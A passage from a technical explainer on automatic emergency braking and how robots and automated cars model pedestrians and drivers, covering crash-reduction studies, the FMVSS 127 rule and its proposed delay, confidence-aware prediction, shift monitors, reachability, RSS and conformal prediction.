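| | Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| | Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Pedestrian AEB, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| | Moderate injury or worse | 7.9% | 2.1 to 13.3% |
| | Serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

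PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), which used the same data, found that the systems had improved, reducing crashes with a vehicle ahead by 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in model years 2021 to 2023.

The choice of control crashes makes it harder to weigh benefits against false alarms. The method assumes that the system cannot affect how often other drivers hit the car from behind, but needless braking could cause more of these crashes. Suppose pedestrian AEB prevented nothing but made a car 10% more likely to be hit from behind. The formula would give 1 − 1/1.1, or a 9% reduction, about the same as the one PARTS found. An increase that large seems unlikely, and PARTS cites comparisons using distance travelled that support its choice of control. The 49% figure for ordinary AEB is much less open to this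 objection, because needless braking would have to nearly double crashes from behind to produce it.

A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that AEB prevented about 111,000 crashes. Cars with AEB ran into a vehicle ahead 115,223 times in the data, and if AEB prevented 49.1% of such crashes, there would have been about 226,000 without it. NHTSA's two Honda investigations together list 50 crashes that may involve needless braking. Complaints certainly miss many crashes, and these cover only one carmaker, but the harm would have to be enormously greater than they indicate to cancel the benefit.

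The margin is much smaller for pedestrian AEB. Cars with it were in 4,173 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, which implies that it prevented about 390 such crashes (confidence interval 160 to 630). A few hundred extra crashes in which these cars are hit from behind would match that number. Those crashes would usually cause less serious injuries than a car hitting a pedestrian, so the system probably still prevents more harm than it causes, but the PARTS data cannot establish this.

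### Pedestrian braking by day and by night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, found a larger benefit for pedestrians. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes a study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of 2017–2020 cars, in which Jessica Cicchino compared identical models with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injury.

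In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Cicchino calculated crash rates per insured year as well as using quasi-induced exposure. The rates per insured year do not depend on a control crash, so needless braking could not have inflated them. But pedestrian AEB was optional on the models in the study, and buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may drive more carefully than those who don't. PARTS studied over 17,000 crashes, more than ten times as many as Cicchino, and its confidence interval excludes a reduction as large as 27%. The two studies covered different mixes of cars and road users, so the true benefit could plausibly range from under a tenth to over a quarter.

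Cicchino had details of the light and the road for nearly 650 of the crashes. Pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so these systems have helped least where people are most likely to die. PARTS found no significant difference between light conditions, but it says its sample may have been too small to detect one.

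Newer systems do better in the dark. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided a pedestrian dummy at night in 60% of runs in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, some cars did better, but others stopped detecting it altogether. These failures are errors of perception, which a better model of human behaviour would not correct.

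### What US law requires

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. That November's amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), confirms that all new light vehicles must have automatic emergency braking (AEB), pedestrian AEB and forward collision warnings. When a collision is imminent, the brakes must work automatically at speeds above 6.2 mph (AftermarketNews, *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*), up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). In the tests, cars must avoid hitting vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

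A car depends more on its model of human behaviour the faster it travels. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², it takes 1.6 seconds to stop from 25 mph, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.2 metres in that time. Stopping from 45 mph takes 2.9 seconds, and the pedestrian covers 4 metres, more than the width of a lane. To stop in time at the higher speed, the car may have to start braking while the pedestrian is still on the pavement and might still wait.

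The rule includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate on the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The car must not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking in either test. Both tests catch perception errors, but neither involves a person, so a car that brakes hard for everyone standing at a kerb could pass them.

Carmakers do not yet have to comply with the rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents them, asked a federal appeals court to review it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how this lawsuit and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration left the rule's future uncertain. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment and is not final, despite the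 title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

NHTSA's main reason for the proposed delay is that 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. The agency has also asked for data on needless braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" that puts road users at further risk. The group also finds the proposal hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

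Nearly all new cars will have AEB in the meantime. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. But the pledge's standard is low: a car can meet it by slowing by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. The delay would therefore mostly affect how well the systems perform, especially at high speed and for pedestrians at night. It would also put off the tests for false activation.

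### Raising the threshold or improving the model

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for intervening or by making the intervention milder. Honda's service bulletin for the Accord and CR-V says the new software changes the circumstances in which the car slows down, or how much it slows. But unless the car also gets better at recognising danger, it will miss more real dangers if it brakes less often. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed braking by one second in Tempe. Complaints are a poor guide to whether such a change has gone too far, because owners notice when a car brakes for nothing but cannot tell when a new threshold has made it less ready for a danger they have not met yet.

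A better human model can reduce both errors. Suppose a car passes 1,000 people near the kerb, and 10 of them step out. Of the 900 who are standing still, one steps out. Of the 100 who are walking towards the road, nine do. The car's model looks only at how close people are to the road, so it gives those standing at the kerb a 3% chance of stepping out and those still walking up to it 0.3%. With a needless intervention costing 1 unit and a needed one saving 99, the results are:

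| Human model | Threshold | Car brakes for | False alarms | Misses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.2% | Everyone | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance only | 1% | People standing still | 899 | 9 | −800 |
| Distance only | 5% | No one | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Corrected | 1% | People walking | 91 | 1 | +800 |

Changing the distance-only model's threshold only trades false alarms for misses, or the reverse, and at best the model provides no benefit. The corrected model assigns a 9% chance to people who are walking and about 0.1% to people standing still. At the same 1% threshold, it cuts false alarms from 899 to 91 and misses from nine to one.

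The corrected model is *calibrated*, which means that events it gives a 9% chance happen 9% of the time. But the model also has to use the signs that distinguish people who will step out from people who won't. A model that gave all 1,000 people a 1% chance would be calibrated too, since 10 of them step out, but the car could not use it to decide whom to brake for.

### Should a machine always err towards acting?

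The threshold for intervening already accounts for the fact that a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually just startles people. A threshold of 1% means accepting up to 99 needless interventions for each needed one. Lowering it further because misses are worse, so that the machine intervenes whenever it is in doubt, would count the same reason twice. In the table, a car that brakes for everyone does no better than one that never brakes.

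The harm done by a false alarm also depends on the situation. Suppose hard braking normally does 1 unit of harm and, when needed, prevents 100. Braking is then worthwhile if the chance that it is needed is above 1%. If a lorry is close behind, the risk of a crash might raise the harm from braking to 10 units. Needed braking then prevents a net 90 units, and the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. A car that can detect what is behind it can allow for this, but one that always brakes when in doubt would put its passengers and the lorry driver at risk. For slow robots the harm is different, because a robot that allows for everything people might do can end up unable to move in a crowd.

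A better argument for acting on a low estimate is that the human model may be wrong. Suppose a car should brake when the chance that a pedestrian will step out is above 1%. The model puts the chance at 0.5%, but experience with similar forecasts suggests that the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The average is 1.05%, so the car should brake. If the two possibilities were 0.1% and 1%, the average would be 0.55% and the car should drive on. Doubt about the model is a reason to intervene only if it raises the average probability of harm above the threshold. To work that out, the machine needs some measure of how far it can trust its model of this particular person.

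## How can a machine tell that its model no longer fits the person in front of it?

A machine can test its model of a person by comparing each forecast with what the person does next. Fisac and colleagues build this test into the noisily rational model, where $\beta$ sets how strictly people keep to their goal. They treat $\beta$ as *model confidence*, the machine's running estimate of how well its human model explains the person, rather than as a measure of how rational the person is, which is the usual reading. If someone steps around spilled coffee that is missing from the robot's model, the robot should lower $\beta$ even though the person is behaving sensibly, because its forecasts for that person have become unreliable.

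### Updating confidence after each step

The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After every step the person takes, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta} P(u \mid x;\hat\beta)\,b(\hat\beta)}$$

Here $b(\beta)$ is the probability of the value $\beta$ before the step, and $b'(\beta)$ is its probability after the step. $P(u \mid x;\beta)$ is the probability of step $u$ from position $x$ under the noisily rational formula.

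Suppose a person can continue towards their goal, sidestep or turn back, and these steps have values of 0, −0.5 and −1. The robot considers only two values of $\beta$, 10 (high confidence) and 0.05 (low confidence), and starts out 90% sure of 10. The formula gives:

| Step | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 99.3% | 34.2% |
| Sidestep | 0.67% | 33.3% |
| Back | under 0.01% | 32.5% |

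If the person sidesteps, the probability that $\beta$ is 10 falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0067}{0.9 \times 0.0067 + 0.1 \times 0.333} \approx 15\%.$$

A second sidestep cuts the robot's confidence in the high value to about 0.4%. Confidence falls quickly because a sidestep is about 50 times as likely under the low value as under the high one. It recovers more slowly because a step towards the goal is only about three times as likely under the high value. After the two sidesteps, the person would have to take eight steps towards the goal before the robot was 90% sure of the high value again.

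When confidence falls, the forecast spreads out. The robot predicts where the person might be under each value of $\beta$, then averages the predictions, weighting each by the current probability of that value. If the robot were certain that $\beta$ was 10, it would put the chance of the person sidestepping three times in the same direction at less than one in a million. With its starting probabilities, the chance is about 0.4%, and after one observed sidestep, the chance of three more is about 3%. A robot that accepts a collision risk of up to 1% could therefore plan a route through the spot three sidesteps away before it sees the first sidestep, but not afterwards.

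The robot has to give old evidence less weight over time, or a long spell of predictable walking would make it slow to notice a change. In the example, after 20 steps towards the goal, it would take seven sidesteps in a row to bring the probability of the high value below 50%. Bajcsy describes mixing a small share of the robot's starting probabilities back in before each new observation. If that share is 10%, the robot can never be more than 99% sure of the high value before a step, and two sidesteps reduce that probability from 99% to about 4%. A larger share makes the robot respond faster but discards more of what it has learned about this person.

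### What the quadcopter test found

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own destination. One version of the quadcopter updated $\beta$ as it flew, and two others kept it fixed, one at 10 and one at 0.05.

| Setting | Smallest distance from the person | Quadcopter's travel time |
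|---|---|---|
| The robot's model is complete | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The person avoids a spill missing from the model | Largest when $\beta$ adapts | Shortest when $\beta$ adapts |
| The person visits two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when $\beta$ adapts |

Adapting $\beta$ therefore increased the distance from the person in only one of the three settings, although it never reduced safety or speed. The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and the human model does not include such reactions either. Omitting them is reasonable for a small drone meant to stay out of people's way, but the test cannot show what happens when a person steps aside for the robot or is startled by it.

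One result is surprising. In the setting with the spill, the quadcopter with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the adaptive one, although low confidence should make a robot more careful. A possible reason is that a very spread-out forecast gives every single spot a low probability. The room was 3.66 metres square, or 13.4 m², and the planner had to keep the quadcopter out of a 0.3-metre square around the person, or 0.09 m². If the person could be anywhere in the room with equal probability, the chance of a collision at any given spot would be

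$$\frac{0.09}{13.4} \approx 0.7\%,$$

which is below the planner's limit of 1%. The quadcopter could then fly anywhere. This calculation leaves out the margin that the planner adds for the quadcopter's own tracking errors, and real low-confidence forecasts are less even, so it may not be the full explanation. But Bajcsy describes the same tendency. With any fixed limit above zero, the planner avoids a smaller and smaller share of the places the person could reach as it looks further ahead.

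The planner also underestimates the risk of collision. The 1% limit is meant to cover the whole plan, but calculating the plan's total risk exactly would mean considering every path the person might take. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest risk at any single moment. If the risk is 0.8% at each of five moments, the planner puts the risk of the whole plan at 0.8%. If the five risks were independent, the total would be 3.9%. The true figure is usually in between, because a person who is out of the way at one moment will probably still be out of the way a fraction of a second later.

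Fisac and colleagues argue that frequent replanning makes up for this optimism, since the robot can change course when the estimated risk rises. That works only if the estimate rises early enough for the robot to act. Bajcsy acknowledges that the method cannot provide a strong safety certificate, and that even a guarantee for one plan would not ensure that the next one was safe.

### Adding confidence to a neural network

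Neural networks that predict movement usually have no $\beta$, but engineers can add one. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, add it to Trajectron++, a network that predicts a most likely value and a variance for a driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the variance by $\beta$. A value of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, while their lowest value, 0.03, multiplies the variance by 33, which makes the spread nearly six times as wide. The automated car then works out everywhere the other vehicle could reach in the next 3 seconds within that range of steering and acceleration. It brakes if its own path crosses any of those places. A second network, trained in advance, lets the car check for a collision in about 4 milliseconds.

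They tried this on two recorded scenes of a kind that is rare in the training data. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the far right lane. In the other, a driver runs a stop sign while the cars around it stay put. In both, a simulated automated car approaches at 21 m/s (76 km/h). The table gives its distance from the stop line when it detected the danger:

| Scene | With model confidence | Without |
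|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

Even at the maximum braking in the simulation, 10 m/s², a car needs $21^2/(2 \times 10)$, or about 22 metres, to stop from that speed. Without model confidence, the car crashed in both scenes. With it, the car stopped before the junction while braking at less than 5 m/s². (A figure caption in the paper gives 37.3 metres instead of 47.8 for the second scene, which would still leave room to stop.)

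The difference is large, but it comes from only two scenes, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest value of $\beta$ by hand on those same scenes. They did not measure how often the wider forecasts would make a car brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. Both scenes also involve drivers, whose vehicles cannot change direction as suddenly as a pedestrian can.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to detect distribution shift while the machine is running, but the machine can measure a prediction's error only after the predicted moment has passed. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres before it can check a 3-second forecast.

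*Forecasting the Past* avoids this problem by testing the predictor on movement the car has already recorded. It splits a road user's recent path in half and gives the first half to the predictor's *encoder*, the part of the network that turns a path into internal signals. An added component, trained for this task, then forecasts the second half, and the car can immediately compare that forecast with the recorded second half. The original predictor stays the same, so its forecasts do not get worse.

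The warning score is the size of the error's gradient, which roughly measures how sensitive the error is to changes in the signals entering the last layer of the added component. On the Shifts recordings, the gradient distinguished familiar situations from unfamiliar ones much better than the error itself, which was almost useless.

The paper reports results as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

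| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shifts: new cities and weather | 71.0% |
| Argoverse: turns or high speeds removed from the training data | 70.3 to 79.2% |
| Simulated intersections, one second before a crash | 96.1% |
| Simulated roundabouts, one second before a crash | 95.8% |

The best earlier method scored 56.8% on Shifts, so 71.0% is a clear improvement, but almost three in ten pairs still come out in the wrong order. On Argoverse, another collection of driving recordings, unfamiliar cases often had lower gradients than familiar ones. The researchers suspect that removing so many paths disrupted the training. A car that treated only high scores as a warning would miss those unfamiliar cases.

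The results in simulation are much better, but the simulated crashes came from one driving program's mistakes, and half of the test episodes ended in a crash. A one-second warning would also leave little margin, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second and takes the same distance to stop when it brakes hard.

Other monitors follow a predictor's errors over time and look for a lasting change. A single large error means little, because errors also vary in familiar traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that errors fall into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 6% to 42% of cases, depending on the predictor and the recordings. A monitor with one fixed threshold could raise false alarms in a busy city centre or miss real changes on a motorway.

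Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, account for ordinary switching between the two groups and add up whatever deviation is left. After each block of errors, the monitor updates a running total:

$$W_k = \max\{0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta\}$$

$D_k$ measures how much the latest block differs from the errors on the training data, and $\zeta$ is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $b$. Suppose $\zeta$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 3. Ordinary blocks with a difference of 0.3 keep the total at zero. If the difference rises to 1.1, the total grows by 0.6 per block and the monitor raises the alarm at the sixth block. Halving the threshold brings the alarm forward to the third block, but a shorter run of unusual errors in familiar traffic can also set it off.

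When the researchers tuned this monitor to catch 95% of real shifts, it raised false alarms in 24% of ordinary cases on highways and 39% in unstructured city traffic. If one city case in 1,000 were a real shift, the monitor would raise about 390 false alarms for each one. A car could reasonably respond to such an alarm by slowing a little, but not by braking hard. Areas with many pedestrians were among the hardest, because the predictor's high and low errors overlapped and it switched between them almost constantly.

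### Does the warning come in time?

A machine that waits for surprising behaviour always reacts with some delay. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate the shortest possible delay by searching for the movements that would most quickly make a robot 90% sure its model does not fit. In their simulated bookshop, the robot assumes that a person walking at 0.6 m/s is heading for the door, and it measures their movement about every 0.45 seconds.

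Starting from even odds on whether its model fit the person, the robot needed 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six measurements, to detect that it didn't, even if the person moved in the most revealing way possible. The delay was shortest in the open space near the door, where someone heading elsewhere could walk directly away from the door. It was longest in a cramped corner, where every available move could be the start of a route to the door. The robot also took longer if it started out more confident in its model.

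Delays like these matter much more for a car than for a slow robot. In 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, a quadcopter flying at 0.25 m/s moves 0.2 to 0.7 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 12 to 38 metres and would need another 14 metres to stop, for a total of about 26 to 52 metres. In the same 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.3 to 3.8 metres, which can be enough to step from the kerb into the car's path.

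The comparison is rough, because a car's sensors measure more often and its forecasts start to widen before it is 90% sure. But measuring ten times as often speeds up detection by less than ten times, since each shorter movement reveals less about where the person is going. Measuring more often also adds sensor noise, which can look like erratic walking. Fisac and colleagues avoided most of this noise by tracking people with a precise motion-capture system, which a car on a public road would not have.

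Bajcsy and colleagues recommend that a robot replan faster than the shortest detection time and take more care around people in confined spaces. A planner can also allow for the longest time it might need to work out what someone is doing. The researchers simulated an automated car turning left while an oncoming driver might turn or go straight. A planner that committed to one possibility after 0.33 seconds often crashed if it started with the wrong guess or no preference. Another planner prepared for both possibilities until the worst-case time for learning the driver's intention had passed. On average it kept just over half a metre between the cars, although the distance varied widely between runs, and it got closer to its destination than a planner that prepared for both throughout.

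### People who look predictable until the last moment

Faster detection does not help if a person gives no sign of what they are about to do. If someone walks along the pavement for 20 steps exactly as the model predicts and then turns into the road, the robot's confidence in its model is highest just before the turn.

In the worked example, the robot initially gives a sidestep a probability of 3.9%. After the person takes 20 steps towards the goal, the figure is only about 1.1%, with a tenth of the robot's starting probabilities mixed back in at each step. Watching the person has made the robot less prepared for the turn. This is reasonable if people who have walked predictably so far will continue to do so, but it is a mistake if the turn depends on something ahead, such as a crossing or a friend on the other side of the road.

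*Forecasting the Past* has the same limitation, because it can only examine movement that has already happened. In these cases, as with the girl hidden behind an SUV in Santa Monica, the machine needs to adjust its caution to the place.

### When a surprise is a courtesy

Sometimes a person departs from the model to help. If a pedestrian stops to let a robot pass when the model predicted they would keep walking, confidence in the model's predictions will fall. The robot may then stop as well, leaving both waiting.

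*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) models a human driver as either a follower, who adapts to the automated car's plan, or a leader, who expects the automated car to adapt. The automated car estimates the driver's role and $\beta$ together. A driver who slows down to make room at a roundabout fits the follower role well, so confidence stays high and the automated car can merge. If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, confidence falls and the automated car protects against every movement the driver could physically make.

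Simulations suggest that the car needs to estimate both the driver's role and its own confidence in its model of the driver. Bajcsy describes one in which the car estimated only the role, and it crashed because it could not detect that neither role fitted the driver. In another, the car used a model that ignored the car's influence on the driver, and it kept avoiding drivers who were trying to cooperate.

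Estimating roles also carries a risk, because a machine can mistake an ordinary movement for courtesy. A pedestrian who slows down to read a message may look like one who is giving way. If the car moves off in response, the pedestrian may walk on without having noticed the car.

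## What safety can be guaranteed when predictions may be wrong?

A machine can avoid hitting a person without relying on predictions of where they want to go, by staying away from everywhere they could physically be. The *reachable set* contains all the places a person could be at a given time under stated limits on movement. If the only limit is a top speed of 2 m/s, the set after 3 seconds is a circle with a radius of 6 metres. A machine that stays outside the reachable set at each moment during those 3 seconds cannot hit the person unless they exceed the limit.

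Avoiding everywhere a person could reach often leaves no usable path. In the 3.66-metre-square room where Fisac and colleagues tested their quadcopter, a person moving at 2 m/s could get from any point to any other within 2.6 seconds. Suppose someone on a street is standing 1 metre from a car's path and could step into it within half a second. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² with no delay is guaranteed not to hit them with its front only if it is travelling at 7 m/s (25 km/h) or less. At higher speeds, there is a stretch of road where the car can neither stop in time nor get past before the person reaches its path. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking, the limit falls to 2.8 m/s (10 km/h).

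### Leaving out only very unlikely actions

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, shrink the reachable set by excluding actions that the human model finds very unlikely. Their robot keeps every action with a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$U(z) = \{u : P(u \mid z) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $z$ combines the person's position with the robot's current probabilities for their goals. The robot treats the remaining actions as equally possible. It works out where each would take the person, updates the goal probabilities as if it had observed that action, and applies the threshold again. The planner has to avoid every position the person could reach this way. The method takes its name from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which describes how such a set spreads over time.

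This helps when a person walks between two modelled goals. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to a step towards goal A, 40% to a step towards goal B, 15% to a step straight ahead and 5% to everything else. Four consecutive straight steps have a probability of 0.15⁴, or about 0.05%. A planner that ignores outcomes below 1% would treat the spot four steps ahead as free. With $\delta$ at 10%, each straight step passes the threshold, so the spot stays in the set.

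Bansal and colleagues simulated this situation with a wheeled robot and a person heading for a third goal, midway between the two in the robot's model. The robot collided with the person when it used ordinary Bayesian forecasts. With the narrowed reachable set, it passed safely without having to avoid everywhere the person could physically go. A test with a real robot and a human participant gave similar results, but the paper reports no collision rates.

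The guarantee holds if every action that is at least $\delta$-likely for the real person is also at least $\delta$-likely under the robot's current beliefs. The model's probabilities can be wrong, as long as they are at least $\delta$ for these actions. If the person wants to reach a bus stop behind them, the model may exclude a step back, and the robot may plan to drive through the place where the person is about to be. A higher $\delta$ gives the robot more space to move in but makes such exclusions more likely. In this example, the model also fixes the person's walking speed, so someone who starts running can leave the predicted set.

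### Standards for what is foreseeable

Engineers can also limit the worst case by agreeing on what a machine may assume about people. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the extreme worst case. They developed their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. RSS turns rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas.

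For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$, and it then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. If the calculated distance is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_r$ is 4 m/s² and $b_f$ is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then about 23 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the safe distance is about 25 metres, so a rear car following at 23 metres may hit it.

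Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$. Setting $b_f$ very high would cover more cases, but the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to choose the values. RSS therefore also relies on a model of human behaviour, one that assumes limits on what drivers will do instead of forecasting what they will do.

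Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because no car can prevent others from hitting it. A car that followed every rule could still kill a pedestrian who moved faster than RSS assumes. RSS does require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but by the time the pedestrian exceeds the assumed speed, it may be too late to stop or swerve.

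The case for a formal model is that driving experience alone cannot prove a very high level of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate at 30 mph would take about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the planning software. A formal proof avoids this testing, but its guarantee holds only if people behave as the proof assumes.

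In April 2022, the engineering organisation IEEE issued standard 2846, which lists assumptions about other road users that developers of automated cars must consider. In slides from shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a "credible or measurable rate". The assumptions about someone crossing the road set limits on their speed, how fast they change direction and their response time. The slides give symbols for these limits rather than numbers. A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find suitable values.

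The results depend heavily on the values assumed. The slides list pedestrian speeds from earlier research, including an average of 1.5 m/s at one crosswalk and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing where they shouldn't. At 4.6 m/s, a person covers 13.8 metres in 3 seconds and is then almost 8 metres outside the circle for 2 m/s. In the earlier street example, a car that had to allow for 4.6 m/s could pass at no more than 11 km/h with no braking delay, and could not pass at all with a delay of 0.3 seconds.

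The list of situations also has gaps. The entry for crossing pedestrians covers people in or near a crosswalk, including those who cross against the signal, but does not clearly cover someone who crosses elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did. IEEE's slides say that the list is not exhaustive. The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, adds that prediction and perception errors are outside the standard's scope and that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

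### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* takes its safety margin from a human model's past errors. When Nakamura and Bansal widen a car's forecasts because model confidence is low, nothing specifies how often the wider forecast will contain the person. Conformal prediction provides such a rate, and it works with any predictor:

1. Collect past encounters that the developers did not use to train the predictor.
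2. Have the predictor forecast where each person will be, say, 2 seconds later, and measure how far off it is.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. With $K$ encounters and an allowed failure rate of $\delta$, select the error with rank $(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.

With 99 past encounters and a target of 95%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the machine stays at least 0.8 metres from the forecast position, plus an allowance for the size of the machine and the person.

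If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. There is therefore a 95% chance that it is among the 95 smallest, which means it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors.

A planner usually needs forecasts for many moments, which can require much more data. Suppose it forecasts 12 steps, and the person should have a 95% chance of staying inside the circles at all of them. Dividing the 5% allowance evenly leaves 0.42% (1/240) for each step. But the required rank, $(K+1) \times 239/240$ rounded up, is higher than the number of past encounters, $K$, until there are 239 of them. With fewer, no past error has the required rank, so the circle has to be infinite. With exactly 239, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded there.

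Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a method that avoids this problem. They give each encounter a single score, the largest error over the whole horizon:

$$R = \max_{\tau} \frac{\text{error at step } \tau}{\sigma_\tau}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_\tau$, a typical error for that step, stops the last steps from dominating the score. If typical errors are 0.1 metres at the first step and 1.2 metres at the twelfth, and the 95th smallest of 99 scores is 2, the radii are 0.2 and 2.4 metres. There is now only one ranking, so the method needs at least 19 encounters, and 99 are plenty. Rahaman and colleagues also take the maximum over all the people in the scene and every time the machine makes a forecast.

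### What does "95%" promise?

The 95% figure depends on *exchangeability*, which means that if someone shuffled the new encounter in with the old ones, nothing about the encounters would give a clue to which was new. Encounters recorded on summer afternoons are not exchangeable with one on an icy night. Successive moments in the same encounter are not exchangeable either, because where a person is now depends on where they were a moment ago. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* that a robot's own actions also affect what it observes next.

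Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over encounters. It is not the chance that a particular person will stay inside the circle. Suppose 90% of encounters are with people whom the predictor handles well, and the other 10% are with wheelchair users whose movements it rarely predicts correctly. If the circles contain 99% of the first group and 59% of the wheelchair users, the overall rate is

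$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 95\%.$$

The guarantee holds even though wheelchair users leave their circles 41% of the time. Developers could calibrate each group separately, but they would need enough data on each group and a reliable way to tell which group a person belongs to.

The errors of a misspecified model can also fall within the 5% of cases that the guarantee leaves out. In the earlier example of a pedestrian turning onto a crossing, the constant velocity model was off by about 4 metres. If 10% of people turn, the 95% radius will be about 4 metres for everyone, including those who walk straight on. If only 3% turn, the radius may be 0.3 metres, and none of those who turn will be inside it. The method is valid in both cases because it does not need a correct human model, but a poor model will produce either very large circles or circles that leave out the people in most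 danger.

The share of future people who stay inside the circles depends partly on which past encounters were sampled. With 99 encounters, it will typically be within about 2 percentage points of 95%, but it could be lower. A person who leaves the circle may move away from the machine and not be hit. Still, one encounter in 20 outside the circle is a lot for a machine that meets thousands of people. A target of 99.9% would need at least 999 past encounters, and the largest error among them would set the radius.

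### Adding a margin for changed conditions

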